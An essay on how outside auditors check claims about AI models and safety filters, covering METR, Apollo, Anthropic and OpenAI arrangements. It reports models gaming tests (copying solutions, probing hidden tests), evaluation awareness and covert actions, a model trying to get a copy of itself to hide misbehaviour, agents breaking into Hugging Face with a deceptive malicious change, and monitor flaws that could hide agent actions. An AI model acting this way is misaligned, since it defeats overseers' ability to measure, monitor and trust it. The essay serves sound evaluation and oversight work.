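The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history instead of solving the tasks. The copied code worked, so it passed the tests. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the test is meant to measure.

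METR has had to deal with this problem in its time-horizon measurements. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it publishes a figure.

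OpenAI reports that the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, and that it fell to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes that came from reward hacking. Another laboratory that ran the same tasks with the same automatic scorer would probably also have got about 13 hours, because someone had to read what the model had done to find the error.

Reading the transcripts wasn't enough to produce a usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these runs.

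| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row is open to an objection. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Discarding the runs removes most of the information about long tasks, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative ones. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can beat the scorer, which may matter for safety but isn't what the test is for. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It did conclude that the model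 was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Two auditors with identical transcripts could have reported 11 hours and 270 hours, depending on how they scored cheating. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance but not for this choice, which mattered more here. The parties should therefore also agree in advance on how to score cheating, and if the choice changes the result this much, the report should give the figure under each rule. Even then, the corrected figure includes any cheating the reviewers didn't notice.

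A trained filter can also score well by a shortcut, without anything resembling intent. Suppose the vendor had a language model write the 1,000 harmful requests, and they all share that model's stock phrasing. A filter trained on similar material may have learned to recognise the phrasing instead of the harm. The auditor can check this by sending harmless requests in the same style. If the filter blocks those too, the block rate reflects the style of the requests.

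### Cars that recognised the test

Researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and another 5 to 20 times. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

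The same two cars passed the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB). One averaged 0.022 grams per kilometre over two runs, about half the limit, and the other averaged 0.016 grams over three. The runs differed very little, which is an excellent result by the standards of reperformance, and more runs would only have narrowed the error bars.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during testing, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists the software's inputs as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These inputs closely matched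 the official test procedure. The procedure was standardised so that results would be comparable, which also made it easy to recognise.

The road measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. One of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues could rule out cold engines because they had tested warm ones, but they drew no conclusions beyond their three cars.

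CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says the university's analysis prompted regulators to investigate. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The EPA then redesigned its procedures to look for such devices. It said in a release, republished by ScienceBlog, that the new tests led directly to the discovery of a second set of violations in larger diesel models.

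### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because the general ability to reason about its own situation is useful for many tasks. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. It affects an audit if the model behaves better or worse when tested than it would in ordinary use.

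Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. It put the model in a situation where a high score could lead the developer to remove the model's abilities or block its release. The model still achieved 99.6% accuracy on the main task. But Apollo found that in 52% of samples from that condition, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. OpenAI reports that in some of these passages the model explicitly called the situation a sandbagging or deception test.

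The 52% comes from only one condition of one task. Across all of Apollo's samples, the figure was 22.1%. It was 0% when Apollo removed the incentive to underperform, so the planted incentive itself probably gave the test away. The 52% also doesn't show that the model changed its answers. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. If each sample counts equally, then even if all the wrong answers came from samples without marked signs of awareness, they would make up less than 1% of those samples. The model therefore did almost perfectly whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test.

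There is evidence that a model's written reasoning does not reveal everything relevant. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. Measurements of the model's internal activity indicated unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed awareness in 0.8%. When GPT-5.6 Sol expressed less awareness, Apollo cautioned, according to the trade news site Forkast, that this was "not an unambiguous improvement", because the awareness might only have become harder to see.

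Changing a model's awareness of being tested is a better way to learn whether that awareness affects its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as hiding important information, from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So in those tests, reasoning about being tested reduced o3's covert actions. These results don't establish whether the same effect exists in GPT-5.5, or how large it would be.

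The GPT-5.5 result therefore shows only that the model didn't sandbag in this test and often appeared to know what the test was for. How it would act if it were convinced that the consequences were real remains unknown. Repeating the evaluation would most likely reproduce both the behaviour and the suspicion. Apollo argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal states to learn more. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the o3 experiment illustrates the point, since a customer with ordinary access can't edit a model's reasoning.

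Sometimes the problem may be bad enough for an assessor to give up. Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Ivanov says in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, that strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons.

### Attackers who do not keep to the list

A block rate is an average over a list that somebody wrote in advance. If s(x) is the chance that request x gets past the filter, the vendor's test estimates

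block rate = 1 − (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n.

An attacker tries a request, sees whether it works, and changes it, rather than drawing requests from that list. After a while he uses the best wording he has found, so his success depends on the highest s(x) he can reach, not the average. A low average over 1,000 requests doesn't limit the highest value outside them. For example, a filter that blocked those 1,000 requests and let everything else through would score 100%.

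The interval around the vendor's 2% miss rate also applies only to requests like those on the vendor's list. If attackers shared one reliable bypass and 30% of the harmful requests in live use relied on it, a filter that stops 98% of the rest would stop about 69% overall, but it would still score 98% on the vendor's list.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop an attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and that a configuration issue then prevented them from verifying the final version of the company's fixes. OpenAI also reports that the version it launched blocked all the serious cyber attacks that its other outside testers had found and verified. This result matters because a fix should at least stop the attack that prompted it. But the test covered only known attacks, so an auditor who repeated it would learn nothing about how the safeguards handle new ones.

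Reporting how much effort an attack took is more useful than reporting a block rate, because it describes what adversaries could or couldn't do. For example, auditors could report that experts who knew the system failed to get through in 200 hours. In its guidance, OpenAI similarly asks testers to define the adversary and the budget, and to use the strongest credible attack within them. OpenAI also warns that too generous a budget can overstate the danger. The result still has limits, because the next attacker may be more skilled or may start from methods published after the test.

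### Reviewing the method

The obvious remedy for a flaw in a test's design is to have someone examine the design. The engineers who audited SWE-bench did this, as did the outside assessors who reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss instead of repeating them.

In those tests, OpenAI's own staff played the malicious actor who retrains the model. The weakest point is the assumption that they tried as hard and as cleverly as a well-equipped attacker would. Re-running their procedure would only have confirmed what it could achieve. But a reviewer could ask what it left out, and OpenAI says the assessors did identify gaps that mattered to the decision.

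OpenAI did not ask for a re-run because equipment and skill are scarce outside the large AI companies. That scarcity raises a concern beyond cost, because a poorly equipped team would probably have achieved less than OpenAI did, and readers might have taken its weaker result as a second opinion that the model was safe. A well-funded outsider can still try the retraining independently now that the weights are public, but if that attempt succeeds where OpenAI's failed, it will be too late to withhold the model.

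Reviewers also miss flaws. Three experts had checked every candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 16% of the problems that passed were flawed. On SWE-bench Pro, the AI agents and the engineers agreed on the type of flaw in 74% of cases.

### Testing the claim by another route

Apollo used its own items, scorer and assumptions to test GPT-5.5, and found that the model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Repeating OpenAI's evaluations might not have revealed this.

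Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each company had the staff and computing power that most outside assessors lack, and each brought tests that the other had not designed or trained its models against. But the two are competitors, so each has an interest in how the other looks. They may also share blind spots, since they train similar kinds of model and hire from the same small field. If a model does badly on a rival's test, the cause may be a flaw in the model or in a test that the rival had tried only on its own systems.

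An auditor's independence is harder to judge when the developer helps set up the tests. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own coding agent. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex.

Evaluators have good reason to accept a developer's advice about the harness when they are testing whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator with a clumsy harness will conclude that the model can't do things that it can do, and harness effects can be very large, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. OpenAI calls such avoidable underperformance a measurement failure. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the record instead of dropping them. A developer that wanted its model to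 look harmless would have no reason to pass on this advice.

The argument against using the developer's harness and guide is that it makes the two tests less independent. If the harness hides a type of failure, or the guide steers testers toward tasks the developer has already considered, both parties will miss the same things, and their agreement will be weaker evidence. The developer's incentives also depend on the claim being tested. An auditor checking a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous can fairly readily accept the developer's advice on raising capability scores, because higher scores would undermine that claim. Advice on how to attack the developer's own safeguards deserves more suspicion, because the developer benefits if the attack fails.

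An auditor should run the developer's harness as a minimum, run its own as well, and report both results along with any guidance the developer gave. The higher score counts when testing a capability, since a real user could choose that harness too, and the most successful attack counts when testing a safeguard. Running both takes more resources, and an auditor who can run only one set-up should at least state whose it was.

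### Measuring in real use

Road measurements caught Volkswagen because the cars were running as they normally did. An auditor could do the equivalent for the filter by examining live traffic. But while the university's researchers could measure emissions directly with an exhaust sensor, nobody has a record of the harmful requests that the filter missed.

Suppose the assistant receives a million requests a month, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter stops 980 of those. The other 20 are among the roughly 999,000 requests it let through, or about one in 50,000. If the auditor's staff read 10,000 of these at random, they would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one miss. They can improve the odds by using a second detector to pick out suspicious messages, but then they will find only the misses that the second detector flags. They can also test the live system by sending harmful requests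 through ordinary customer accounts, but somebody has to invent those requests.

To test how its models respond to hacking requests, OpenAI uses real conversations with identifying details removed, and adds artificial ones for situations that are important but rare in actual use. It notes that the combined set is deliberately difficult and doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Such a test is more realistic than one made only of invented conversations, but its score isn't an estimate of how often the safeguards fail for customers.

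Monitoring in use can also reveal behaviour that no test was looking for. OpenAI monitored GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company and shared incidents it found with METR, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because this suggested it would catch worse ones. But METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, testing before release can't settle whether such models misbehave less or are better at avoiding detection, and finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

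## What the auditor may see and publish, and what it takes on trust

The filter's auditor can learn a lot from outside, with a customer account, a list of requests and enough time. But an outsider can't find out whether the vendor ran its test five times and reported the best run, or whether an engineer switched the filter off for a week in March. Only the vendor can open the records that would answer those questions. A contract signed before the work starts usually also gives the vendor a say in which findings the auditor may share.

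### Levels of access

The table runs from what any customer can use to what few people outside a developer ever see.

| What the auditor can use | A claim that the auditor can first check at this level |
|---|---|
| The public product | The filter blocks 98% of these requests when an ordinary customer sends them |
| The model with its safeguards off | The model knows too little about weapons for a missed request to do much harm |
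| Raw reasoning traces | The model wrote nothing in its reasoning about suspecting a test |
| Internal records, such as logs, incident reports and abandoned runs | The filter was on all last quarter, and the vendor ran the test only once |
| Staff | The engineers who ran the test describe it the way the company does |
| Code and training data | Nobody trained the filter on the requests in the test |

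Auditors ask for raw reasoning because a product may show its users only a summary. The order of the rows is approximate, since an auditor may interview engineers without reading any code. Deeper access doesn't replace shallower access. An auditor who has read all of the filter's code still has to send requests to the live service to find out how it behaves.

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system. With the filter's weights, an auditor could calculate which change to a request would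 most reduce the chance of the filter flagging it, instead of trying wordings one at a time. The auditor could also retrain the model behind the filter to see whether refusal training had removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

An auditor with more access can try everything an outsider can, so if it finds no way around a safeguard, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than an outsider's failure would be. A successful attack that uses this access is harder to interpret. If it requires the model's weights and real attackers will never have them, it may be only weak evidence of danger to customers.

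Later proposals would give auditors access to more than model weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the framework by Brundage and colleagues as the source of the argument that credible audits need deep access. In October 2026, METR proposed that outsiders who study unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee with similar questions. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that includes training code and the company's simulation tools.

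According to The Decoder, METR had already said that investigators of an incident in which an AI agent misbehaves should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A transcript may show that an agent broke into a server, but investigators have to examine the training to find out whether a particular training run taught it to do so. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

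Most of the people making this case are assessors, who would benefit from wider access. But the pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026 is some evidence that they are right. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A customer couldn't have tested that system, because OpenAI uses it on its own agents.

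### Why developers hold things back

Assessors often need the information that developers least want rivals to have. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that this had led to disputes and redactions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. For example, the amount of computing power behind a model helps an assessor judge how much more capable it is than the last one, but it would also interest any competitor. Assessors also work for several developers, so a company has to worry about what they will remember when they work for a rival.

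Sharing secrets with an auditor also increases the risk of theft, because every outside organisation that holds them is one more place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. The developer's staff also have to spend time collecting records, explaining them and answering questions. A large developer can spare a few engineers for a month more easily than a filter vendor with ten employees can.

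Some precautions reduce these risks without keeping the evidence from auditors. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and CNA reports that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Auditors also need to keep their test requests secret, because a vendor that obtains them can train its filter on them. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, keeps prompts in reserve so that it can replace the ones in use. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

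Security and trade secrets are good reasons for withholding information, but a company with an embarrassing record would give the same reasons. Readers who have seen neither the record nor the reason for withholding it can't tell the two cases apart, so they need an assessor who has seen both and whose contract allows the assessor to say which case applies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

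In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work or systems in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk very low but not negligible. METR spent a little over two months examining that argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. METR criticised the evidence and arguments that Anthropic presented rather than building a separate case.

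METR began on 20 August with an unredacted draft. Anthropic also shared a critical review by one of its internal teams, unredacted samples of data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence that it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy in Opus 4. METR had permission to ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

METR then sent Anthropic a written checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide an ability relevant to the risk. Another was that the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. The last ones concerned METR's access, including whether it was seeing raw reasoning. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic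 to let its own employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

The checklist was most useful when METR questioned one of the replies. If developers penalise a model during training for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the problem to miscommunication inside the company. A written assurance can therefore be wrong even if the person who signs it is honest, because they may not know what another team did.

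To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is encouraging, but one interview is very weak evidence about a company with many teams.

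METR also compared the redacted report with the original. The cuts were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR agreed that they protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. It judged only one group of cuts material to its own assessment. These covered the growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) behind Opus 4, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. The public version still omits this information, but at METR's suggestion it says that Anthropic shared it with METR.

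An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. Between the two versions, Anthropic changed the report and answered some objections in conversation or in writing. The two models did not change between August and October, so the lower count reflects a better argument about them rather than a lower risk.

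Two of the three remaining significant issues concerned what Opus 4 might do without writing it down, such as hiding a harmful goal or recognising a test. The third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low. It had checked some of the reasons for that conclusion and accepted others on Anthropic's word.

| Claim | What METR did |
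|---|---|
| The public report marks every redaction | Compared it with the unredacted version |
| Opus 4 is unreliable on long, complex tasks | Read Anthropic's results, and had measured the model itself for earlier work |
| Anthropic's monitors are accurate | Read evidence from Anthropic, and considered a test of its own but decided that its data didn't fit |
| The checklist answers are true | Asked follow-up questions and interviewed one employee |
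| Effective compute grew by the stated amount | Read an account of the method, but could not verify the estimate |
| Nobody reported a breach of Anthropic's safety policy related to sabotage | Accepted Anthropic's statement |

When METR announced the review, it said that it had needed to assume good faith for many of the claims, and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. As the checklist shows, a dishonest developer could give ten false answers and choose which test samples to send. It could also count on an assessor who meets one volunteer being unlikely to meet the one employee who knows about a problem. The review gives readers good reason to think Anthropic's argument was sound if the facts were as Anthropic stated them.

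### What the assessor may publish

Confidentiality terms also limit what readers learn from an assessment, and these terms have varied widely between developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said evaluators could publish freely if they had tested a model already in public use, but needed its approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents in which developers describe the tests done on a new model.

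METR worked under a similar restriction when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two sides informally agreed that the staff would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it made no changes it considered problematic. METR also says that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and for that reason asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

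An unused veto may still affect a report, because the writers know about it while they draft. But assessors do publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, four competitors agreed to give up their veto over the public report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before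 publication, but METR did not need their approval. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Each company could also leave the project without public notice any time before it approved the disclosure of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that companies removed a number of interesting supporting details and that the public report doesn't mark those cuts.

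METR chose to hold some things back. It wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and hopes that later assessments will have clearer standards for disclosure.

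The arrangement for the summer pilot at OpenAI was more restrictive. OpenAI received a private 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently reveal that it had done so. CNA reports that the assessors expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Under the best of these terms, the assessor may tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters, but readers still can't check the reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, draws partly on an earlier review for which METR read five passages missing from the public version of a report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence, so that readers know when they are relying on METR's judgement alone.

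### Embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works temporarily inside a company, with some of the access its staff have. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to inviting such assessors in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, promising "employee-like access". Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what the assessors could publish.

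#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks at the company, use its hardware, and have roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the assessors as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The assessors are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the need justifies it. The assessors can't share their work even with other METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic.

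Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

These terms apply only to the highest of three planned tiers. Lowest-tier assessors investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier assessors get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards. For now, readers who hear that "embedded evaluators" have checked Anthropic's models need to know which tier the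 evaluators were in.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because the banks know their own risks better than any outsider does. It concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The most obvious difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

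| Assessor | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it (six people, four months) | OpenAI approves which staff the team may talk to, and may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
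| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests (six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned) | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity, to monitor and correct training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Goodfire's work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an audit, because its researchers will help OpenAI improve the models. The other three will examine OpenAI's claims.

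OpenAI says that assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. That access is deep enough to reach the bottom row of the access table. It's still much narrower than an employee's, because OpenAI and the assessor agree on the scope first and OpenAI supplies what that scope requires. An employee who notices something odd can search the company's messages or ask a colleague.

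Apollo's team may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer without that approval therefore couldn't discuss a complaint about OpenAI with Apollo without the company knowing. METR had better terms at Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact volunteers and other employees privately.

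If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this based on the conversation alone. It can look for logs that independently establish it, or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Such a rule has a sensible basis, since the engineer may be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for informal remarks by its staff. An attestation also puts the company on record as making a statement it might otherwise deny. But it is still only the company's word, and the company chooses when to give it. If the weekend's logs don't exist, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

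The redaction rule is better for readers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo in the first place, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

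Critics say this falls short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another. She argued that conversations with staff matter because they show outsiders what they have missed. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but pointed out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

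OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

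Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to the right tools may be enough to test four stated claims about covert behaviour, but it isn't enough to find a problem that nobody put in the scope. The main advantage of employee-like access is that it can let auditors find such problems. On the published terms, METR's team at Anthropic comes closer to that kind of access than any of the four teams at OpenAI.

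### What the auditor never sees

An audit's scope, set in advance, determines much of what the auditor may see and publish, and what it must take on trust. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI's guidelines covered recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days to better test for catastrophic risks. METR (2025) made useful suggestions within those bounds, but did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

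The investigation after the Hugging Face incident had tighter limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test. OpenAI invited in two METR employees and a third researcher, from Redwood Research, and agreed on seven questions for them to answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists topics outside those questions, including earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model at the centre of the incident. OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

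Within the scope, an auditor depends on someone at the company to find and hand over the right records. The auditor may not notice that a file is missing, and the person who left it out may not have known it existed. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they reported gaps in their data, the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit, they discovered that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent and not a stage in a project, as they had thought. They probably wouldn't have caught this mistake if they had stopped after two days.

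Auditors can rely less on the company's selection. The filter's auditor could ask for an index of every test run and choose which ones to examine, then compare the index with a record that the testers don't control. If the vendor pays for computing by the request, the June bill will show whether it sent 1,000 test requests or 5,000. The auditor can also ask the company to attest that nothing relevant is missing. METR's checklist for Anthropic included a broad assumption of this kind, that the company knew of no other information essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. An attestation doesn't prove that the records are complete, but it makes a deliberate omission harder to excuse later.

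### Too much to read

An auditor can also have more evidence than anyone could read. OpenAI gave the three Hugging Face investigators about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To read every transcript during their six days on site, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 a day. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues call these agents "often-unreliable", and Greenblatt later wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

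In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second AI check the behaviour, and it suggested that the first AI might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. They saw no sign that either AI had understated the deception on purpose. But GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the transcript reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. A model that tends to treat a certain kind of misconduct as reasonable may both commit that misconduct and overlook it when reviewing transcripts.

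A second AI reader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A check by people is more reliable, and they don't have to read everything. Suppose the AI marks 1,000 transcripts as harmless. If people read 59 of those, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the AI missed a problem in fewer than about 5% of the 1,000. Nearly 50 transcripts could still contain a problem, so the auditor should say how many transcripts people read as well as how many the AI processed.

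## Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor with all the vendor's logs and enough time to read them can still report the wrong result if it depends on the vendor. The vendor may choose the auditor, pay the fee, decide whether to renew the contract and offer the auditor's staff better-paid jobs. This dependence gives the auditor reasons to report a better result than the evidence supports, and it may do so without noticing.

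### How a capable auditor comes to report the wrong result

Suppose the vendor pays an auditing firm $60,000 a year to re-run the test, in which the filter must block at least 97% of 1,000 harmful requests. The auditor counts 34 misses, so the filter has failed, but writes 20 in the report. This is deliberate misreporting because the auditor knows the true figure, and anyone who re-scores the logs can prove the report wrong.

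Unconscious bias is harder to find. Suppose instead that 950 requests are clearly blocked, 20 clearly get through, and 30 have ambiguous outcomes, such as a warning followed by half an answer. The filter fails with a rate of 96.5% if the auditor counts 15 of the 30 as blocks, but passes with 97.1% if the auditor counts 21. An auditor who hopes to keep the client might count six more as blocks than a stranger would, and sincerely defend every decision.

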